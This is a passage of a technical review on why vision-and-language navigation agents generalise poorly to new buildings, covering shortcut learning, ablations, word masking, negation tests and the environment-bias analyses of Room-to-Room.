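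General vision-language models have a similar weakness. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) finds them severely insensitive to word order. It suggests that their training allows this, because the models learn to match images with captions and can often find the right caption without using the order of its words.

The two path-ranking agents made almost no use of "left" and "right" but still succeeded in 55.9% and 66.5% of episodes in unseen buildings, so ignoring structure is not overfitting in the usual sense. An agent that relies only on nouns may do about as well in a new building as in a familiar one, as long as the routes in the new building are no harder to tell apart.

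### Why such associations pay off in training

Room-to-Room has about 77 training paths per building, and Anderson and colleagues report an average of 117 viewpoints per building. Each path visits five to seven viewpoints and has three instructions. An average viewpoint therefore lies on about four training paths, so a dozen instructions may mention the same staircase. More instructions for that house would add new wording but no new staircases. In *LightNav-0* (2026), going from an eighth of the training environments to all of them raised success on Room-to-Room by 16.7 points, while an eightfold increase in data alone raised it by 13.2 points.

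The small vocabulary has a similar effect. The first agent could use a word only if it was mentioned at least five times, but those five mentions can come from just two paths, possibly in the same house. Common nouns occur in many houses, but a single noun is often enough to identify the right move. If only one of the available moves leads to stairs, the agent can choose it from the word "stairs" alone and gains nothing from the rest of the phrase.

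The routes also limit how much the agent needs to understand. A viewpoint has about four neighbours, and a shortest path never turns back, so there are usually about three ways to continue. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent told to "turn left at the couch" may not need to see the couch if there is only one possible left turn.

Yu, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Take the Scenic Route*, tested how often an agent could succeed by following common routes without any instruction. They counted how often a large set of shortest paths used each link between viewpoints in the training buildings. A simple agent then took the most common link at each of five steps. It succeeded in 35% of validation-seen episodes, compared with 12% for random moves and 66% for the Speaker-Follower agent. Following common routes depends on the buildings rather than the wording of instructions, but it reduces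 what an agent has to learn from language.

Yu and colleagues then trained an agent on additional routes from random walks, which use the links much more evenly. The fairest comparison is with the same agent trained on additional shortest paths, since both were trained with teacher forcing. Random walks lowered success in seen buildings slightly, from 54.0% to 53.0%, and raised it in unseen buildings from 33.8% to 38.9%, so the gap shrank from 20.2 to 14.1 points.

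Information theory gives a way to express how little the rest of a sentence may be worth in training. Let $a$ be the correct move, $v$ the view, $w$ one word and $\ell$ the whole instruction. The lowest average loss an agent can reach is the entropy $H$ of the correct move, given what the agent uses. An agent that uses only the one word therefore pays an extra

$$H(a\mid v,w)-H(a\mid v,\ell)$$

Suppose an agent has three equally likely moves, so the entropy without an instruction is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. If the word "stairs" identifies the correct move 95% of the time, and one particular alternative is correct otherwise, the word reduces the entropy to about 0.20. If the full instruction removes all doubt, "stairs" accounts for 0.90 of the 1.10 reduction and the rest of the sentence for only 0.20. *APT* (2026) makes a related argument that when the scene almost determines the instruction, a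 robot model that ignores language has nearly the same training loss as one that uses it.

### Shortcut learning

The same problem occurs throughout machine learning, where it is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when a cow stands on a beach. A pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and based its prediction on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals, much as an agent that knows only dark wooden stairs would in a new house.

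Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, while a shortcut works on both and fails only on data of a different kind. It is reasonable to call the link between "stairs" and dark wood overfitting if each building counts as an example, since the agent has learned from 61 buildings and fails in others from the same collection. If each episode counts as an example instead, the link is a shortcut, because it still works for new instructions in the training buildings.

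Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show mathematically why variety matters. They consider a dataset with two equally large parts that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Within each part, task and viewpoint are independent. Over the whole dataset, the association between task and viewpoint is

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the sum of four entropies, those of the tasks and of the viewpoints in each part. If each part has a single task and a single viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the association is 1, so the camera angle gives away the task. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the association falls to 0.33. It also falls when the parts overlap.

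Xing and colleagues observed the effect in three models trained on a large collection of separate robot datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, the models instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different dataset in the collection. Training houses are loosely similar to these datasets, since each house has its own stairs and routes.

### How many words does it take to learn "not"?

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested whether a wider range of words and objects makes an agent less dependent on the combinations it has already seen. Their agent moved around a simulated 3D room with two different objects in random positions. When told to "find a box", it earned a reward for going to the box and looking at it, and when told to "find a not box", it earned the reward for finding the other object.

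The agent trained on the plain command for every object, but on the "not" command for only some of them. Hill and colleagues then tested "not" with eight objects whose names the agent had seen only in plain commands, including a teddy, a racket and a rubber duck. There were two objects in the room, so choosing at random would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Objects trained with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
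|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When trained with six objects, the agent followed its training commands perfectly but did worse than chance on new ones. When told to find something that was not a teddy, it was more likely to go to the teddy. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not" as a reference to the other objects in its small training set, rather than as a general operation. Training on commands without "not" probably contributed, since the agent was always rewarded for going to the named object. With 100 objects, separate exceptions become harder to memorise and a general rule becomes more useful.

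The same type of agent did much better with verbs. It lifted objects with near-perfect accuracy even when it had only been trained to find them. But this is an easier test of sentence structure, because in "lift a helicopter" the noun identifies the object and the verb identifies the action, so the agent can handle each word separately. In "find a not helicopter", the noun's usual object is the wrong answer, so the agent has to combine "not" with "helicopter".

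The set of 100 words also included many kinds of furniture and electronics that were absent from the smaller sets, so the type of object may have mattered as well as the number of words. The experiment tested new combinations of words, not new buildings. Hill and colleagues consider it notable that a fairly general "not" emerged from only 100 objects. But Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, argue that the agent's "not" remains too dependent on its training experience, and that such models map chunks of instruction to chunks of action. An accuracy of 0.78 is compatible with both views, since it is well above chance but far below what a person would achieve on such a simple command.

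Pretraining has not removed the difficulty with negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that vision-language models often perform at chance level when tested on it. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) notes that robot training data help little, because existing demonstrations come with affirmative commands. To address this, the paper pairs each hand-written negated command with the affirmative commands that would satisfy it and the one it rules out.

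### What each meaning predicts

The three kinds of fault should show up in different tests.

| Fault | New sentence, known building | New building | Key word masked | Phrases reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual action | Fails if the word now calls for another action | Fails if the layout does not suit the habit | The habit disappears | Little change |
| Link to one building's objects | Works if the words are familiar | Fails if the object looks different | Costs more in seen buildings than in unseen ones | No specific prediction |
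| Ignored structure | Fails if familiar words combine in a new way | No extra failures due to appearance | Large loss for salient words, little for others | No change, even if the route described changes |

Ignoring the structure of instructions can still indirectly widen the gap between performance in seen and unseen environments. In a familiar house, an agent that uses only the nouns in an instruction may succeed because it remembers where routes past the piano usually lead. In a new house, it has no such memory to make up for the words it ignores.

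Masking experiments need a control, because removing any words makes an instruction harder to follow. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) therefore compares masking all the object words with masking the same number of random words. To detect whether an agent has linked words to particular buildings, researchers would also have to compare how much masking lowers performance in seen and unseen environments. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) made this comparison for city streets and found no difference in how the agent used object or direction words. But masking object words hardly affected that agent in either setting, so the result is weak evidence about indoor object words such as "staircase".

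A test that reorders instructions should include some changes that alter the route and others that preserve it. An agent that understands the sentence should change its behaviour only when the route changes, while one that ignores sentence structure should behave the same way in both cases. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) compared two wordings of the same object-placement goals in three robot models, and one wording led to a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often. The models are therefore sensitive to wording, but the two versions differed in both the order of the objects and the words for spatial relations, so either difference could be responsible.

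A dependency parse should help most when the agent ignores sentence structure, because it links a word such as "not" to the noun it modifies. It might also weaken some habitual responses to single words, if the agent learns to respond to phrases instead. But a parse contains no information about what stairs look like. If performance drops in unseen environments mostly because the agent has linked words to the objects in particular buildings, adding a parser should do little to reduce the drop.

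## Do agents use the words and images they are given?

A dependency parse can help an agent only if the agent's moves depend on the instruction. To measure this dependence, researchers run ablations, experiments that remove one input or component and measure how much performance drops. They can train the agent without the input, which shows how well it can do the task without it, or remove the input only at test time, which shows how much a trained agent relies on it. The results can differ because an agent may learn to rely on images that it could have done without.

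### Training without images or without words

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) retrained the first Room-to-Room agent with some of its inputs replaced by zeros. The architecture stayed the same, and every version still received its own previous action and a list of currently available actions (an agent facing a wall cannot go forward). The table gives success rates in per cent for teacher forcing, which keeps the agent on the correct path during training, and student forcing, which lets it stray.

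| Inputs | Teacher forcing, seen | Teacher forcing, unseen | Student forcing, seen | Student forcing, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction only | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Under teacher forcing, the language-only agent succeeded in 22.1% of episodes in unseen buildings, against 19.6% for the full agent. A 2.5-point lead is small for a test in 11 buildings, so this is weak evidence that images do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Even the agent with neither language nor images did slightly better than the random agent, which succeeded in 16.3% of unseen episodes. Thomason and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the training moves. For example, a left turn rarely immediately follows a right turn, and an agent can learn to go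 forward an average number of steps.

Under student forcing the order is reversed, and the full agent succeeds in unseen buildings 21.8% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the language-only agent. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the full agent sees more of each building during this kind of training and so gets better at matching words with images. But most of the reversal comes from the language-only agent getting worse. Switching to student forcing lowered its success rate by 8.2 points and raised the full agent's by only 2.2.

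This is expected from how student forcing works. The agent often strays from the path during training, and the correct move is then to head back, in a direction that depends on where the agent is. The instruction does not describe the way back, and an agent without images cannot tell that it has strayed. Under teacher forcing, the agent never leaves the path in training, so the correct move always follows the route in the instruction. The agent with neither input drops the most after the switch, from 17.1% to 3.2%.

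How well an agent can navigate using only language also depends on what the instruction contains. Room-to-Room instructions often list the turns, but the word "fridge" gives no directions. Thomason and colleagues ran the same ablation in simulated kitchens, where the agent has to approach an object mentioned in a question, such as a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. The full agent succeeded in 77.7% of episodes in seen kitchens and 18.1% in unseen ones, while the language-only agent succeeded in 4.0% and 3.5%.

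### How an agent can find its way without images

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two stronger agents that choose among neighbouring viewpoints, setting all image features to zero in both training and testing. Without images, the Speaker-Follower agent's success rate under student forcing fell from 53.3% to 29.7% in seen buildings but rose from 29.0% to 31.7% in unseen ones. Under teacher forcing, its success rate in unseen buildings rose more, from 29.0% to 35.2%. The other agent was a simplified version of the self-monitoring agent. Its success rate in seen buildings fell by 26.7 points under student forcing and 9.7 under teacher forcing, but in unseen buildings it fell by less than one point in either case.

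Here the agents without images did well even under student forcing, unlike the one that Thomason and colleagues trained, probably because they still have the local layout. The zeros replace what the camera shows, but the agent still receives the direction of each neighbouring viewpoint as a sine and a cosine. If it measures angles clockwise from the way it is facing, a neighbour directly to its left is at −90°, which gives a sine of −1 and a cosine of 0. Those numbers are the same in every house, so a link between "left" and a sine near −1 still works in a new building, while a link between "couch" and the image features of one couch may not.

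Distances are also fairly predictable. Viewpoints are about 2.25 metres apart, so "go straight for 5 metres and stop" means roughly two moves forward, which an agent can carry out without seeing anything. These agents probably follow the direction words and rely on the graph of viewpoints, which may allow only one left turn, to narrow their options, so their success doesn't show that they ignore language. Agents that move through continuous space aren't given a list of neighbouring viewpoints, so geometry should help them less.

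The images were of some use in new buildings too. Hu and colleagues paired separately trained self-monitoring agents and averaged their scores for each move. Pairs with images succeeded in 43.5% of unseen episodes, pairs without images in 41.0%, and mixed pairs in 46.9%. The agents with and without images must therefore succeed in partly different episodes, though their overall success rates are almost the same.

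### Route habits

In a seen building, images also let the agent recognise where it is. The agent needs this recognition to follow common routes, a habit that Yu and colleagues found quite effective in seen buildings but which is useless in a new one. This may partly explain why images helped in seen buildings in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

Yu and colleagues traced the habit to Room-to-Room and its synthetic extensions, whose routes are shortest paths, which tend to use the same few connections. For each viewpoint, they computed a skew factor, which is the probability of the most common exit divided by the probability it would have if all exits were equally common. If a viewpoint has four exits and 70% of the routes leave by one of them, the factor is 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. Many viewpoints had high factors in the shortest-path data, but in a dataset of random walks, 96% had a factor close to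 1.

The random walks never revisit a viewpoint and end at least 3 metres from where they began, and a trained model writes their instructions. With teacher forcing, as reported above, training on these walks works better in new buildings than training on additional shortest paths. With student forcing, the additional shortest paths gave the best result in seen buildings, 61.6%, but only 29.7% in unseen ones. Student forcing gives the agent practice in recovering from mistakes, but this evidently did not stop it from learning habits specific to one building.

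An agent can also learn habits about the order of moves that don't depend on the place. Baghaei, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos (2025) studied this in *Follow the Beaten Path*, using two datasets of routes through street-view images of Manhattan, Touchdown and Map2Seq. They reduced each route to a pattern such as "forward, right, forward, right, forward, stop", counting consecutive forward moves as one. Touchdown has more than 9,300 routes but only 85 patterns. Their agent is a language model fine-tuned on instructions and text descriptions of landmarks, which a separate vision model picks out of the street images. The agent succeeds if it stops within one viewpoint of the goal.

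In the first test, the agent received the instruction for a different route. It completed 5.0% of the Touchdown routes when the other route had the same pattern and 2.9% when the pattern was different, compared with 20.9% with the right instruction. On Map2Seq the figures were 6.0%, 1.9% and 39.1%. Matching the pattern helped slightly, but most of the agent's success depends on details that only the right instruction contains.

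Baghaei and colleagues then trained the agent on routes that shared no patterns with the test routes, and compared it with an agent trained on the same number of routes that did share patterns. Both agents were tested in a part of the city they had not trained in. Without shared patterns, success fell from 18.0% to 10.6% on Touchdown and from 31.4% to 28.0% on Map2Seq. An agent that simply carried out one phrase after another would do equally well whether or not it had seen the whole sequence of turns before. These habits can lower performance in a new area even if every word and landmark is familiar, so a drop in unseen environments does not by itself show word-level overfitting.

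To fill in the missing patterns, Baghaei and colleagues generated 10,160 artificial examples that covered every pattern with up to seven turns. Success rose from 36.8% to 39.3% on Map2Seq but fell from 23.2% to 22.6% on Touchdown. They suspect that the examples fit Touchdown badly because its routes start with the agent facing a random direction.

### Masking words

*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* tested trained agents with part of the instruction masked. It masked either the object words, defined as all nouns, or six direction words: "left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop". Each test had a control that masked the same number of random words. The table shows the change in success rate relative to its normal level. EnvDrop and FAST, an agent that can backtrack, use recurrent networks. Recurrent VLN-BERT and PREVALENT are pretrained Transformers. The last three agents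 navigate the streets of Touchdown.

| Agent | Normal success (%) | Object words masked | Control | Direction words masked | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 49.8 | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| FAST | 63.9 | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | 53.3 | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT | 57.1 | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| RCONCAT (outdoor) | 11.8 | −34% | −44% | −73% | −22% |
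| ARC (outdoor) | 15.2 | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |
| VLN-Transformer (outdoor) | 16.1 | −6% | −15% | −45% | −8% |

Masking object words lowers EnvDrop's success rate from 49.8% to about 32%, a relative drop of more than a third. Masking the same number of random words, as a control, lowers it to about 34%, a relative drop of 31%. Only about 2.5 points of the drop from masking object words are therefore due to the kind of word.

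Subtracting the control also reverses the comparison between agents. PREVALENT then relies on object words more than EnvDrop does (12% against 5%), whereas the raw figures show a much larger drop for EnvDrop (−36% against −20%). The pretrained Transformers probably cope better with any missing word because their pretraining included guessing masked words.

An average Room-to-Room instruction has 29 words, of which about 5.8 are nouns and 2.1 are direction words. Dividing the loss beyond the control by these counts gives a rough loss per word, which is larger for direction words in all four indoor agents. For EnvDrop it is 0.9% for a noun and 5.6% for a direction word, and for the other three it is about 2% for a noun and between 4% and 5% for a direction word. These estimates treat the effects of missing words as additive, which they may not be.

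Masking nouns hurts the outdoor agents less than masking random words. This may be because the random words sometimes include direction words, rather than because nouns confuse the agents. Nouns make up 16.8% of a Touchdown instruction, so a random control of the same size masks each direction word with a probability of about one in six. For an agent like ARC, which loses 90% of its success without direction words, that could easily hurt more than losing all the nouns. ARC also has a separate component for deciding when to stop, and "stop" is one of the six masked direction words.

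One proposed explanation for why outdoor agents make so little use of nouns is weak image recognition. Unfamiliar surroundings are probably not the reason, because Touchdown's original test routes run through the same part of Manhattan as its training routes. The agents neglect phrases such as "traffic barrel" and "red car" even in streets they have trained in.

### Replacing words and hiding objects

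If masking a word lowers success, the agent makes some use of it. Replacing it with a wrong word better tests whether the agent acts on the word's meaning. *Which way is 'right'?* provides the clearest case. Masking "left" and "right" lowered the success of its step-by-step agent, Recurrent VLN-BERT, by 8 points, while swapping them lowered it by 16, so the wrong word must often have sent the agent the wrong way.

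The two path-ranking agents in the same study barely reacted to either change. The suggested explanation is that an agent that sees a complete candidate path can check whether the things mentioned in the instruction appear along it. One of the two, VLN-BERT, was then given extra training to make it pay more attention to directions. This training added examples in which the images of the correct path were out of order, and more practice in guessing masked spatial words. The agent's success rate rose from 55.9% to 60.6% in unseen buildings and fell from 66.7% to 64.9% in seen ones, which narrowed the gap from 10.8 to 4.3 points. After this training, swapping "left" and "right" lowered its success rate by 3.2 points.

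This is the best sign so far that relying on nouns can contribute to the gap, but it is not conclusive. The shuffled images alone raised unseen success to 59.0%, and they may have helped in ways unrelated to direction words. A more direct attempt failed. In the same training buildings, the researchers generated 6,000 instructions made up almost entirely of turns and distances. With these, the agent did better in seen buildings (68.0%) and worse in unseen ones (54.5%), and made no more use of direction words than before.

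*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* also replaced object words with random ones, which produced instructions such as "Go left down the portrait toward the sofa fountains". The Transformer agents did worse with wrong object words than with masked ones, which the authors take as evidence that these agents are better at linking object words to what they see. But pretraining may have taught the agents to cope with masked words, in which case masking would disrupt them less even if they were no better at making that link.

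The evidence on numbers is weaker. Replacing the numbers in street instructions lowered VLN-Transformer's success by 11%, compared with 6% for the control, and the paper concludes that the model can reason about numbers to some extent. With about 1,000 instructions and a normal success rate of 16.3%, that difference is about eight episodes.

The same study also blanked out the objects that the instruction mentions, filling each one with the average colour around it. EnvDrop's success fell by 10%, compared with 8% when the same number of random objects were blanked out. Across six indoor agents, the extra loss from hiding mentioned objects rather than random ones was only 2% to 5%. Masking the object words, by contrast, lowered EnvDrop's success by 36%. If an agent used the word "couch" mainly to look for the couch, hiding the couch should be about as harmful as hiding the word.

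Part of the difference arises because masking any word disrupts the agent. Nouns can also help without a matching object, since "hallway" or "stairs" gives some indication of the route's shape. And an agent may still easily guess a hidden sink from the tiles around it. Still, the result suggests that agents rely less on matching nouns to objects than one would expect from their success rates.

The agents do depend on their images in other ways. Blanking out all visible objects lowered success on Room-to-Room by 34% to 67%, and mirroring some of the views lowered it by 30% to 59%. This is compatible with the finding that agents trained without images do about as well in new buildings, because an agent trained with images relies on them even if another agent could have learned to manage without them.

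All these tests measure whole episodes, in which one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Yang and colleagues avoided this by measuring only the next move after an added command. They compared three agents by the average probability each gave to correct moves.

| Agent | Stop | Turn | Go to an object | Go to a room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7% | 27.1% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| EnvDrop with better image features | 66.8% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 26.8% |
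| HAMT | 71.7% | 43.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

The agents are ordered by success on the full task, with HAMT the best. HAMT is much better than EnvDrop at turning and somewhat better at stopping, but hardly better at going towards a named object. Progress between these agents on the benchmark therefore comes more from better use of direction words than of object words.

### Small changes in a blocks world

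Buildings are so complicated that it is hard to change one thing without affecting others. Dan, Zhou and Roth (2021) used a much simpler environment in *Generalization in Instruction Following Systems*, a board with up to 20 unlabelled blocks. The instruction describes which block to move and where to put it. One model they tested picked the right block in 48.9% of cases. They then made changes that should not matter, or whose effect is obvious, and counted a case as correct only if the model was right both before and after the change.

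| Change | Correct before and after (%) | Same, after extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Shift every block slightly | 23.6 | 46.5 |
| Remove up to three irrelevant blocks | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| Mirror the board and swap "left" and "right" | 28.1 | 35.4 |
| List the blocks in a different order | 42.3 | 44.1 |

The first three rows are worst cases, because Dan and colleagues searched for the synonyms, shifts and removals that would do the most damage, so they are a poor guide to how often the model would fail in ordinary use. The mirrored board is better evidence, because there is only one way to mirror a board. The model solved only 57% of the mirrored versions of boards it had originally got right (28.1/48.9). If it had learned "left" and "right" as opposite relations, it should have solved nearly all of them.

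The extra training, which added examples with the same kind of change as in the test, almost removed the effect of small shifts, but the model still failed in most cases when irrelevant blocks disappeared. Even this success is limited, because researchers can only add examples of changes they have thought of. The model was also brittle to changes that didn't involve words. It depended on the number of blocks and the order in which it received their coordinates, neither of which has anything to do with the instruction.

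### Instructions that mention an absent object

Replacing "sofa" with a random noun produces an instruction that no person would give, so it is unclear what the agent should do. More recent work uses sensible instructions that have a false premise but a right answer. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) took instructions that send an agent to an object in a Matterport3D building and had a language model replace the object with a plausible one that is not in the room. An object detector then searched every view of the room to confirm that the new object was absent. In a manual check of 5% of the pairs, fewer than 2% had errors.

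Each false instruction has a true counterpart with the same starting point and room. The test in unseen buildings has 718 such pairs. The agent has to reach the room, search it, and report whether the object is there.

| Agent | Reached the room (%) | Reached it and answered correctly (%) | Correct answers among those that reached it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 63 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 66 |
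| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 56 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 64 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 66 |

Su and colleagues added a "not found" answer to DUET, the trained map-building agent mentioned earlier. NavGPT, MapGPT and Gemini rely on general models without navigation training. Su and colleagues' own system, ROAM, uses DUET to reach the room and a language model to search it. The last column is the second column divided by the first. Since half of the instructions are true, an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time once it had reached the room. None of the agents does much better than that, so the object's name has only a modest influence on what they report.

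One reason is that agents stop searching too early. DUET saw an average of 69.5% of the objects in the room, and Su and colleagues note that imitation learning gives it no clear signal that a search is complete. They therefore score the search as well as the answer. A correct answer earns the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, multiplied by a factor that is 1 if its search was as long as a reference search and smaller if it was shorter or longer. An agent that answers correctly after seeing 80% of the objects, but walks twice as far as the reference, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. DUET averaged 4.2% and the better version of ROAM 6.1%.

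The language models in this test are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well search more thoroughly. The design will remain useful because only an instruction about a missing plate reveals that an agent has learned to go to the kitchen table whenever it reads "plate". Such an agent can succeed on every ordinary instruction about plates.

### Which ability failed?

Su and colleagues also examined the episodes in which ROAM wrongly reported that an object was missing. In 55.7% of them, ROAM failed at navigation and never reached the right room. In 31.0% it had trouble recognising the object, and in 13.3% it searched badly.

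*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of diagnosis. The researchers divide an agent into perception, memory, planning and decision, and compare the output of each with a reference. For planning, for example, the reference is a near-optimal route from a program that has the full map. When an episode fails, they go back to each error, substitute the reference output at that step, and let the agent continue. If the episode now succeeds, the error was a cause of the failure. If there are several such errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

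One study tested three recent agents in simulated buildings, using instructions that a language model wrote and then varied to provoke failures. For an agent called ApexNav, the study's method attributed on average 72 failures to perception, 66 to memory, 53 to planning and 60 to decision. The search for new test instructions deliberately gives less weight to abilities that have already produced many failures. This brings the four counts closer together, so they do not show how often each ability fails in normal use.

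As a check, Chen and colleagues replaced the faulty ability's output with the reference output. This repaired between 81% and 97% of failures, and the rate was highest for decision errors. The result supports the method. However, the reference outputs come from programs with information the agent doesn't have, so a repair shows that better output would have been enough, not that the agent could have produced it.

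The main limitation for studying word-level overfitting is that understanding the instruction is not one of the four abilities. If an agent reads "turn right at the piano" and turns too early because "right" alone triggers the turn, its route will differ from the reference and the method will record a planning error. An agent that understood the sentence but misjudged the layout would get the same diagnosis. To tell them apart, researchers would have to add a fifth reference, a correct interpretation of each phrase, and test whether a failing agent succeeds when given it.

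## Is the drop in new buildings caused by language or by vision?

On Room-to-Room, the best evidence suggests that agents do worse in new buildings mainly because rooms and objects look different there. Unfamiliar wording seems to contribute almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) by examining the instructions, the navigation graph and the images in turn. However, they ruled out language by checking only whether the wording was familiar, and an agent may have seen the word "stairs" hundreds of times and still have linked it to the wrong thing.

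### Is the wording in new buildings unfamiliar?

Instructions for a new building may mention different objects and layouts, so an agent might fail there because the sentences are new to it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared each validation instruction with the training instructions, using two standard measures of text overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "Walk down the stairs and stop" and "go down the stairs and wait" share four of their six words, so they score 0.67. BLEU-4 measures how many of an instruction's words and phrases of up to four words also occur in the training instructions.

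The validation instructions for seen and unseen buildings overlapped with the training instructions to about the same degree. Success rose with overlap in both sets, so familiar wording helps. But when Zhang and colleagues compared instructions with equal overlap, the agent still did clearly better in seen buildings.

This amounts to splitting the gap into two parts. Let $P(s)$ be the share of instructions with overlap $s$, and $f(s)$ the success rate on those instructions. Then

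$$\text{gap}=\sum_s\left[P_{\text{seen}}(s)-P_{\text{unseen}}(s)\right]f_{\text{seen}}(s)+\sum_s P_{\text{unseen}}(s)\left[f_{\text{seen}}(s)-f_{\text{unseen}}(s)\right]$$

The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from less familiar wording in unseen buildings. It is close to zero here because the two sets have nearly the same mix of overlaps, so nearly the whole gap is in the second sum, which compares equally familiar instructions. Even a clear difference in the mix might add little to the gap. Suppose the agent succeeds in seen buildings on 60% of the instructions that closely match training and 52% of the others. If half of the seen instructions matched closely but only 30% of the unseen ones did, the first sum would be 0.2 × (60 − 52) = 1.6 points.

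Room-to-Room is not a hard test of unfamiliar wording, though. When Hong and colleagues plotted language-model embeddings of its instructions, the evaluation instructions fell in the same region as the training ones. About 28% of the distinct words in the evaluation instructions do not occur in training, compared with 67% in their own dataset, which deliberately varies the style. Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore explains the gap on this benchmark, but it does not show that an agent would cope with a user who speaks differently from the annotators.

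### Does the agent memorise the floor plan?

Next, Zhang and colleagues considered the navigation graph of each building. They retrained their agent with all image features set to zero, as Hu and colleagues had done, so that it had only the instruction and the graph. It succeeded in 38.5% of episodes in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones. With images, it succeeded in 56.1% and 47.5%. The agent therefore did worse in unseen buildings only when it had images, which added 17.6 points in seen buildings but only 6.5 in unseen ones.

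Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that the graph alone does not produce the gap, which is narrower than their own conclusion that the graph is not a dominant reason for it. An agent without images can hardly tell which building it is in, so it could not use a memorised floor plan even if it had one. An agent with images might recognise the hallway of a training house and then follow the route that most training paths took from there. The gap would then depend on the images, but the agent would be using them to recall a layout. This is plausible because Yu and colleagues found that common routes alone lead to the goal in 35% of seen episodes.

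The agent without images also provides evidence about habitual actions, the first of the three meanings of word-level overfitting. If single words triggered moves that suited only the training buildings, this agent should have done worse in unseen buildings than in seen ones, since it had little input besides words, but it did not. Such habits may still cause failures on new routes, though they seem to hurt performance about as much in seen buildings as in unseen ones.

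### The unknown half of a known building

Validation-seen paths mostly reuse viewpoints from training, so success on them cannot show whether an agent knows the whole building. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the training buildings again in two ways, once with a vertical boundary between areas of the same building and once by floor. They trained the agent on one side of each division and tested it on both sides and in the usual 11 unseen buildings. The table gives success rates in per cent.

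| Division | Training episodes | Known part of a known building | Unknown part of a known building | New building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard split) | 88.3 | 56.1 | – | 47.5 |
| By area | 87.3 | 58.9 | 52.6 | 46.7 |
| By floor | 94.7 | 62.5 | 47.8 | 42.4 |

With buildings divided by floor, success dropped by 14.7 points when the agent moved to an unseen floor of a building it had trained in, and by another 5.4 points in a new building. With buildings divided by area, the two drops were 6.3 and 5.9 points. About half to three quarters of the total drop therefore occurs in buildings the agent had trained in.

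Zhang and colleagues call the first drop a path-level effect and the second an environment-level effect. The second is less certain. If outcomes within a building have a correlation of 0.05, the illustrative value used above, a difference of 5 or 6 points between these test sets has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Both versions also use the same 11 new buildings, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

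They also found a region-level effect, meaning that success falls with distance from the training paths. For a test path $x$, they computed

$$d(x)=\max_{v\in x}\ \min_{v'\in T}\ \text{dist}(v,v')$$

where $T$ contains all viewpoints on training paths and $\text{dist}$ is the walking distance along the graph. The inner minimum gives the distance from one viewpoint to the nearest training viewpoint, and the maximum picks the most remote point on the path. With the division by area, the agent succeeded on 56.3% of paths that were 5 to 13 metres away by this measure, and on 43.6% of those at 22 metres or more. With the division by floor, success fell from 58.5% at 5 to 10 metres to 44.1% at 18 metres or more.

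The most remote paths in known buildings were thus about as hard as paths in new buildings, where the agent succeeded in 46.7% and 42.4% of episodes. Training in a house seems to help an agent little if it has never been near the rooms it is tested in. But the trend may have other causes. Only large buildings have paths 22 metres from the nearest training path, and large buildings may be harder to navigate. Floors also often differ in function, so an agent that trained downstairs may have seen few bedrooms.

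Zhang and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to houses and rooms having their own styles. Neighbouring rooms often share flooring, doors and furniture, while distant rooms may share only the kinds of object they contain. This would explain the decline, but so would memorised local routes, which are also useless far from the training paths.

### Replacing the image features

The agent usually receives ResNet features for each view, which are 2,048 numbers that describe the picture in detail, including colours and textures. In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced these features with four coarser descriptions and left the agent and its training unchanged.

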